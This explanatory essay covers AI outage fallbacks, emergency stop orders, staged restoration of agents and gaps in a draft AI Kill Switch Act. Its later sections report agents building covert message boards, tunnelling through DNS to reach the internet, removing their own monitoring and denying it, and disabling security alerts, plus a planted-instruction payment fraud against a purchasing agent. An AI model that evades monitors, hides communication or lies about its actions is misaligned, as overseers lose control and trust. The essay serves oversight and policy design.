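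An agency also abuses the power when it spares a company, and courts rarely correct this because the company has no reason to complain. In July, Hugging Face had better evidence of the attack than any official, but the Kill Switch Act would give victims no right to request an order or receive an answer. The EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. An American law could go further by requiring the agency to answer a victim's request within hours and give written reasons if it refuses.

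## Keeping dependent services running during a stop

A government order to withdraw a model, a provider's own decision to suspend it and a failed server all look the same to a deployer at first, because in each case its requests stop getting answers. The homeware chain may have had nothing to do with the incident, but it still has to keep its shelves stocked.

### Which tasks can wait

ITPro quotes Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, advising companies to prepare by listing the critical processes that use a model, the provider behind each one, and the data and systems it touches. The deployer also needs to know how long each task can wait and whether a half-finished step can do harm. The homeware chain's list might look like this.

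| Task | How long it can wait | What to do when the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| Searching complaints for reports of fires or shocks | Minutes | Staff take over at once |
| Answering delivery questions | An hour | Show customers the tracking page and queue the rest |
| Reordering stock | A day or two | Finish or cancel the current order, start no more, then use a fallback |
| Paying suppliers | Until the due date | Hold unsent payments, and let staff pay what falls due |
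| Writing product descriptions | Weeks | Leave it |

Reordering and payment have to stop safely because they commit money. The other tasks can stop at any point. The most urgent one is also among the easiest to replace, because staff can search the complaints for words such as "smoke" and read the matches first.

Some dependencies are hidden inside software the deployer buys. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that the coding tool Cursor had problems on 3 September 2026 and blamed them on failures of Grok and Claude, models from SpaceXAI and Anthropic. A company that used Cursor but had no contract with either provider might not have listed them as dependencies.

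### Four fallbacks

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that the deployer has already written and tested the fallback.

| Fallback | Readiness | Quality | Chance of sharing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Minutes | Close to normal | High if the provider's login, network or servers failed |
| Rival provider's model | Minutes, if the rival has room | Close to normal | Low for the provider's own faults, higher for mistakes that models have in common |
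| Fixed rules | Minutes | Good for routine cases, poor for unusual ones | Very low |
| Human staff | Hours, and limited by who is on shift | Good but slow | Very low, unless they need the same systems |

An older model worked as a fallback in June because the government's order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary faults, however, often affect a provider's old and new models together. On 3 September, errors affected Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.8 as well as the newer Opus 5, according to International Business Times. Models from one provider tend to share infrastructure, which Microsoft's *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found was the main cause of incidents in the company's language model services.

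OpenAI had a failure of this kind on 25 July, when a faulty configuration cut off a service that handles logins and took down ChatGPT, Codex and the interface for customers' own software together (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers reversed the change by 2:50 a.m. Pacific time, but a second bug let an automatic system restore the faulty configuration, and service failed again from 4:24 to 4:58. A deployer that returned to OpenAI at 3 a.m. would have had to switch away again within an hour and a half, so it makes sense to stay on the fallback for a few hours after the first report of recovery.

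A rival's model avoids that problem but may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend heavily on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models.

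These studies didn't test purchasing agents, but their results are a reason to choose the fallback according to the cause of the stop. A rival's model is a good substitute when a server has failed. But if the original model has misread "cases of twelve", the rival's model may misread it too, and using it to check the orders would miss many of the shared errors, so fixed rules or people are a safer fallback.

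For kettles, a fixed rule could order the quantity sold in the same two weeks last year whenever stock falls below a set level. This would miss a sudden rise in demand for red kettles but would not order 6,000 of them. Staff can handle a limited number of unusual cases. If the agent normally places 400 orders a day and three buyers can each place 60, the buyers can cover only 180, so the chain should decide beforehand which products take priority.

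### Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026

Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail at once. The times the companies published, all Pacific, allow a rough test of how useful a second provider was on the morning of this outage.

- Claude: errors from 6:23 to 9:16 a.m.
- Grok: an outage from 6:30, which lasted three hours and 37 minutes according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.
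- ChatGPT and Codex: a routing error from 7:43 to 8:17, then more errors until OpenAI closed the incident at 9:15.

A Claude user with Grok as a fallback would have gained seven minutes of service. A user who switched to ChatGPT would have had service until 7:43 and then lost it for 34 to 92 minutes, compared with almost three hours for someone who relied on Claude alone. This comparison counts each outage as total, but only some requests failed.

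Claude and Grok may have failed together because they run in the same data centre. In May, Anthropic agreed to run Claude on Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre near Memphis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says it's unclear which partners the outage affected. Anthropic said only that the cause was an infrastructure issue, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that no public information confirms a common cause.

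OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. That explanation does not support the guess by some users on X, reported in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, that people switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded OpenAI.

Deployers should ask a prospective fallback provider whose machines it uses and on what terms. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as reserving the right to take back the computing power supplied to Anthropic if the company's AI harms humanity. Willison calls this a new supply chain risk, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

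### Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025

Fallbacks can also fail, as they did in a longer outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Late on 19 October 2025, two automatic programs interfered with each other while updating address records and left the address of a widely used database service blank. Problems in the Northern Virginia region lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

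Servers that were already running kept working, but until 10:36 the next morning, customers who tried to start new ones got errors or servers without a working network connection. A deployer whose standby server was already on could have used it immediately, but one that planned to start a server in an emergency would have waited almost 11 hours.

AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then blocked legitimate customers for nearly three hours. Another automatic failover system removed healthy equipment from service, and engineers had to turn that system off to restore connections. At call centres that used Amazon's telephone software, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. The homeware chain's human fallback would fail in the same way if its buyers needed the same cloud to log in or make calls.

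### Finding the half-finished orders

Before switching, the retailer should pause the old agent program. Otherwise it may resume when the model returns and place orders that staff have already placed.

Suppose the model stops at 10:12 with 14 orders in progress, each with its own reference number. Staff compare the retailer's database with the wholesalers' records.

| In the retailer's database? | In the wholesaler's records? | Orders | What staff do |
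|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Check the quantities |
| No | Yes | 3 | Add them to the database so that nobody orders again |
| Yes | No | 2 | Check for a deposit, then resend with the same reference |
| No | No | 3 | Check for a deposit, then treat as new |

If one of the two missing orders turns up late, the wholesaler can recognise the repeated reference and reject the second copy.

A fallback model also needs the context of the conversation it takes over. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this with a program that switches between providers. When the program forwarded the whole conversation, the new model recalled an earlier fact in 99.2% of 750 switches. As expected, it almost never did so when the program forwarded only the last message. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells such software, and they present forwarding only the last message as standard practice.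 But they also describe a leading product, LiteLLM, as forwarding the identical request, which normally contains the whole conversation. The benefit over existing products may therefore be much smaller than their comparison suggests.

Some errors during a switch raise no alarm. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes two processes that saved the same conversation at once. One erased the other's addition, but the system reported success. After a switch, staff should therefore check the number and value of orders as well as whether the fallback is answering. The same tests produced a more visible failure when 100 agents retried simultaneously after a brief fault and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. OpenAI reports that customers' retries slowed its own recovery from one outage, so the random delays described earlier matter for fallback providers too.

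### When the largest provider stops

Even a well-tested switch to a rival provider won't keep a service running if the rival has no spare capacity. Suppose three model providers carry 50, 30 and 20 units of traffic, each at 75% of capacity. Their capacities are then about 66.7, 40 and 26.7 units.

| Provider that stops | Traffic it carried | Room at the other two | Traffic dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
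| Largest | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Middle | 30 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Smallest | 20 | 26.7 | None |

If the largest provider stops, the other two can take about 17 of its 50 units of demand, leaving a third of all traffic unserved. Even this assumes that customers spread across the two according to their spare capacity. If they all try the middle provider, it faces 80 units of demand with capacity for 40, while the smallest still has room.

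Priority rules determine who gets the 16.7 units. Suppose 10% of each provider's traffic is urgent, such as work for hospitals, 30% has to be done the same day, and 60% can wait. The largest provider's 50 units then consist of 5 urgent, 15 same-day and 30 that can wait.

| Rule | Urgent work served (of 5) | Same-day work served (of 15) | Work that can wait served (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1.7 | 5 | 10 |
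| Most urgent first | 5 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Most urgent first, and rivals delay 3.3 units of their own customers' work that can wait | 5 | 15 | 0 |

If the rivals take requests first come, first served, they drop two-thirds of the hospitals' work while still processing product descriptions. Sorting by urgency fixes this without affecting the rivals' existing customers. To fit in all the same-day work as well, the rivals would have to delay only 11% of their own work that can wait. AWS made a similar choice during its outage, when it slowed background jobs to prioritise requests that someone was waiting on.

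Users with urgent needs should enrol beforehand, as they do for priority telephone services. Each should also have a fixed allowance, so that a hospital cannot use the urgent queue for non-urgent work such as sending its newsletter. Selling priority is simpler, but it would put a rich games company ahead of a small clinic. Paid priority also does not help when the service itself is faulty. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June its Priority Processing requests slowed down along with ordinary ones.

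Most of the homeware chain's orders could wait, so it would get no capacity from a rival if the largest provider were stopped. Its realistic fallback is a fixed rule and three buyers.

### Paying for spare capacity

The other two providers would need 33.3 more units to take over all of the largest provider's work, which would increase the industry's present total by 25%. They would need only 3.3 more, a 2.5% increase, to cover just the urgent and same-day work. They could avoid buying those 3.3 units by offering a discount to customers who agree to wait during an emergency. They would need more extra capacity if the providers were busier. At 90% of capacity, the other two would have only 5.6 units to spare, enough for the urgent work and almost nothing else.

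In this example, capacity for urgent and same-day work runs short only when the largest provider stops. Its customers should therefore pay for most of the reserve, perhaps through a fee for guaranteed capacity at a rival. The fee would also give some of them a reason to move to a smaller provider, which would reduce the shortage.

Customers will still spend too little on fallbacks, because some of the benefit goes to other people, who are safer if officials can stop a dangerous model without closing a hospital. This is a good argument for public money, or a legal duty to keep a fallback, in health care and emergency services, but a weak one for subsidising fallbacks for kettle orders. Guccione expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they can't afford to invest in as many models, but a fallback can also be a fixed rule in a spreadsheet, which costs little apart from the time to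 test it.

### Dependence and the decision to stop

The more people rely on a model, the stronger the evidence a cautious official or provider will want before stopping it. In the earlier example, a stop could avoid harm of 1,000. If no throttle is available and shutdown would cause losses of 300 to dependent services, stopping is worthwhile only when the incident is more than 30% likely to be real. If fallbacks reduce those losses by 90%, the threshold drops to 3%.

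This argument rests on incentives, and the June case barely tests it because officials acted within three days of Fable 5's release, before many customers could have come to depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials use it too aggressively. That objection is weaker when customers can keep working, though officials might then order stops too casually.

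An official can count on a fallback only if someone has tried it. Hospitals and other essential users could run on theirs for one day every few months, then tell the provider the date and how much of their normal work they completed. Before anyone had to order a stop, the provider would then have a reasonable estimate of how much work would be lost.

Automatic switching to another provider can defeat a stop as easily as it can defeat a throttle. Suppose a provider cuts off the kettle agent for paying the fraudster. If the retailer's software then forwards the whole conversation to a rival's model, the planted instruction goes with it, and the payments may continue. A provider that refuses a request should therefore say whether the cause is a fault or a safety stop. The software can switch by itself after a fault, but if the provider reports a safety stop or gives no reason, any task that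 spends money should wait for a person.

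## Restoring a system and lifting an order

While buyers and fixed rules keep the homeware chain's shelves stocked, someone has to decide when the agent can be switched back on. That decision is easy to make too early. OpenAI took its compromised package store offline on 5 July 2026 and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but just after midnight its agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI says that in those two days its staff removed the agents' shared credential from new research work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests agents could send to it. The agents then found a different flaw and also built a new message board by writing notes in folder names instead of in files. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first message board was open, so they may have learned to look for one, and rebuilding a server does not remove what a model has learned.

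*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat. Lifting containment while the threat remains brings back the original danger.

### From a stopped agent to a working one

Suppose instructions planted on a wholesaler's web page led the kettle agent to send deposits to a fraudster, and the firms have stopped the agent. The retailer could restore it as follows.

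1. Account for every copy and credential. The retailer lists each server, timer and token that the agent used, then asks the wholesalers, the cloud host and the payments firm which logins they saw. A login that is missing from the retailer's list may belong to a copy that is still running.
2. Preserve the evidence. The retailer saves the agent program, its memory and its logs. It asks the model provider to keep the weights of the exact version involved, because a newer version might not repeat the mistake.
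3. Find the cause. Staff show the saved web page to an isolated copy of the agent and see whether it tries to pay the fraudster. They also ask why the program let the agent pay an account it had never paid before.
4. Fix it. Staff delete the planted instructions from the agent's memory, and a person now has to approve every new payee.
5. Test the fix. The isolated copy reads the original page again, then reworded versions of it. Staff also check that the agent can still buy kettles.
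6. Return the agent to limited use. It handles one order in 20, with a low spending cap.
7. Widen its use in stages, each with a minimum length and a named person who approves the next.
8. Set the conditions for stopping again, such as a single payment to an unapproved account. Staff should write these down before the limited return, when nobody yet has a reason to explain a bad result away.

A fix works only once it is installed on the affected system. While testing its own defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew that it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they have since released one. The retailer should check the corrected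 code and also confirm that the server is running it.

Each stage has to last longer than it takes for a fault to be noticed. Suppose a misdirected deposit goes unnoticed for a week, until the real supplier asks for its money. In that week the agent would place 2,800 orders at its normal rate of 400 a day, but only 140 if it handled one order in 20. If the retailer widened the agent's use after three days because no supplier had complained, it would be acting before suppliers had noticed that their money was missing.

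The retailer also has to convince the other firms. It could use a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). For the kettle agent, the claim might be that it cannot pay an unapproved account, supported by the program's settings and the test results. The context would be homeware orders through three known portals, so the retailer would need a new argument if it later let the agent send emails. If every firm accepted the same safety case, they would not have to decide separately when to reconnect, as ION's clients had to.

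### Testing behaviour as well as availability

Routine checks on an online service measure whether it answers, how fast it answers and how often it returns an error. The kettle agent would have passed all these checks while paying the fraudster, because its requests were valid and its payments went through. A behavioural test instead gives the system a chance to do something wrong and records what it does.

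OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two such tests of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company rates as critical for its hacking ability. In one, models were given the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with bait in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. In the other, an automatic reviewer refused something the model tried to do. The model failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it.

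Yet Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that in early October, an Astra agent doing programming work inside OpenAI removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. Another agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off alerts to the security team. According to OpenAI, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. The earlier test had measured what Astra does after a clear refusal, so its result could be accurate and still not predict what happened in October, when nobody had refused anything.

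A system can also do well on a test and still fail in the situations the test covered. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time.

When a test finds no faults, the number of trials limits what the result can prove. If the kettle agent handles 300 test orders without a mistake, its true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At 400 orders a day, that would be four faulty orders a day. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 faultless orders, or 75 days of normal trade. These calculations assume that the test orders resemble real ones and that the agent does not behave better when it recognises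 a test.

Testing is better at finding reasons to keep a system stopped than at proving it safe to restart, so a system that passes still needs limits on its use, spending caps and conditions for stopping it again.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A model in RL training may run code and use tools, so it can cause harm before release.

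| What OpenAI stopped | Until | Stated condition, or work done before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, after agents took over the package store | 7 July | Blocking the flaws already found |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks after it began | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | 28 August | Validated safeguards, and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
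| RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 1 October | Simulated attacks, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |
| The training run that reached the internet in September | Not resumed | None, because OpenAI abandoned it |

In every case, OpenAI judged for itself whether it could restart.

None of these pauses stopped everything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first halted its most advanced models in research where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately and gave safety research priority for the new, more secure environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products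 continued in August. This resembles the staged return described above, but OpenAI staged it by type of work instead of by group of users.

OpenAI's condition for the largest run seems to have changed. In August, the company wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaved as intended, before going ahead. When it announced the restart on 1 September, it said that new safety and security requirements were in place but gave no result that the smaller runs had been required to reach. The results may have been good, but outsiders cannot compare them with a standard that OpenAI never published. They also cannot judge whether OpenAI is keeping its general commitment to slow or stop work that poses an "unacceptable safety risk" until someone specifies how to measure that risk.

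In September, a research model in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in its network controls. The environment blocked direct requests to search engines but did not filter DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of websites. The model hid questions in the names it looked up, and the chatbot's answers came back the same way. According to Clubic, OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours, until someone stopped it manually. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system had failed.

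The model ran about two hours longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts allows. The monitoring worked, but the means of acting on it failed. Before restarting a system on condition that it can stop it again, a company should trigger the shutdown on purpose and time it.

OpenAI paused more widely this time, for 11 days, and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found flaws and faulty settings that let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October. It did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there may still be routes that take more effort.

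OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also describes moving its most advanced models to offline training environments. Clubic reports that the models now learn to browse on a stored copy of the web, and that OpenAI requires a simulated attack before each major training run. Anthropic had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks earlier. Removing the connection is more reliable than monitoring it, because it does not depend on someone reacting to an alert in time. The isolation is still incomplete, because researchers direct the experiments remotely and OpenAI's test agents found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

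The two agents that weakened their monitoring did so within days of the October restart. If an alert from a monitor is enough to stop an agent again, losing contact with the monitor should be enough too. The monitor could send a signal every minute from a machine that the agent cannot reach, and a separate program could stop the agent when the signal does not arrive.

### Who decides that it is safe

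A company that imposes a pause on itself can usually end it without anyone else's permission. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies can also drop promises to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

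A company that has paused its own work also loses money and time each day it waits, so its managers may be too ready to accept that a condition has been met. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

An official who has ordered a stop has the opposite incentive, to keep the system offline. The official will take the blame if the system causes harm after it returns, while the provider and its customers bear the losses from another week offline. The official may also be reluctant to admit that the order was a mistake. If officials name no test for lifting the order, as happened with Fable 5, outsiders can't check whether they waited too long or not long enough.

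An independent evaluator has less at stake in the date of the restart, provided that neither side can punish it for an unwelcome answer. But it needs to be able to return and check repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. An evaluator's contract should therefore include a second visit and the power to report publicly that a fault remains.

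Courts can end an order that officials had no power to make or could not justify. They are less suited to deciding whether a repaired agent is ready, a technical question whose answer may change with every test. A judge could instead order the agency to let an evaluator examine the repair by a certain date, and to give reasons if it still refuses to lift the stop.

### Expiry dates and renewals

An order can also expire without anyone deciding to lift it. Expiry ends only the legal ban, and neither expiry nor any other timer should restart the system.

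A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other party, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and a longer ban requires a hearing. A similar time limit suits orders issued in an AI emergency, when officials may have only a few hours' evidence. Officials then have to review their decision and justify extending the order. If they cannot, it lapses without the provider having to prove them wrong.

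The main argument against short orders is that repairs can take a long time. The US order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. The regulator lifted it 20 months later, after approving new flight software and requiring new pilot training. With 14-day orders, officials would have had to renew the ban 43 times. If they mistakenly failed to renew the ban one time in 20, the chance of it ending too soon would reach 37% after nine renewals. A company could also stop cooperating and wait for the order to expire.

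An expiry date does not guarantee a serious review. In May 2025, the US Energy Department used a 90-day emergency order to keep a Michigan coal plant open, then renewed it in August and again in November. Officials can renew an order by copying the old one and changing the date, unless the law requires them to produce new evidence.

The better choice depends partly on the kind of incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents, where the danger ends once people break the connection that caused it, from cases where an AI system works against its operators. It favours automatic stops designed for a quick reset in accidents, and deliberate measures that stay in place until someone has verified the result when a system resists control. Such a system might behave well until the order expires and then resist again, so an expiry date would be the wrong safeguard.

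A sensible law could limit every emergency order to a short initial term, perhaps 14 days, and let officials extend it for longer periods after a hearing. For each extension, officials would have to state what remains unsafe and what evidence would settle the matter. If a system had hidden copies of itself or falsified its records, the order could continue without an end date, but the provider could ask for a review every month. Officials would therefore bear most of the burden of proof at first, and more of it would shift to the provider when there is evidence that the system resists control.

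### What the AI Kill Switch Act omits

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the AI Kill Switch Act sets deadlines for challenging an order but no end date for the order itself. A company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, but the draft gives the court no deadline to decide.

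These provisions let a company argue that the order was wrong, but they do little for one that accepts the order and then repairs its system. If it completes the repair on day 10, the time for reconsideration will have run out on day 2, when its staff were probably still looking for the cause. It could go to court, but the order may have been justified when the Secretary issued it. From day 61, the draft offers no route at all. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, and general administrative law might help if officials ignored a request, but the draft does not specify what the company would have to prove.

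The required audit doesn't fill the gap, because it checks whether the company carried out the order, not whether the repair works. The company's best argument for restarting might be that a continued stop is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed. It might also argue that it complied with an order to stop inference by stopping, and that nothing forbids it from starting again. Few lawyers would advise a company to rely on this second argument, given the fines for defying an order.

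None of the forty documents that Perez surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume. He thinks existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the kind of reopening seen in the staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Congress could give companies the right to apply for release whenever a repair is ready, and set a deadline for the answer. The company that finished on day 10 would submit its evidence that day, and an independent evaluator would have until day 15 to test the repair. By day 17, the Secretary would have to allow a limited return or explain in writing which test the system had failed.
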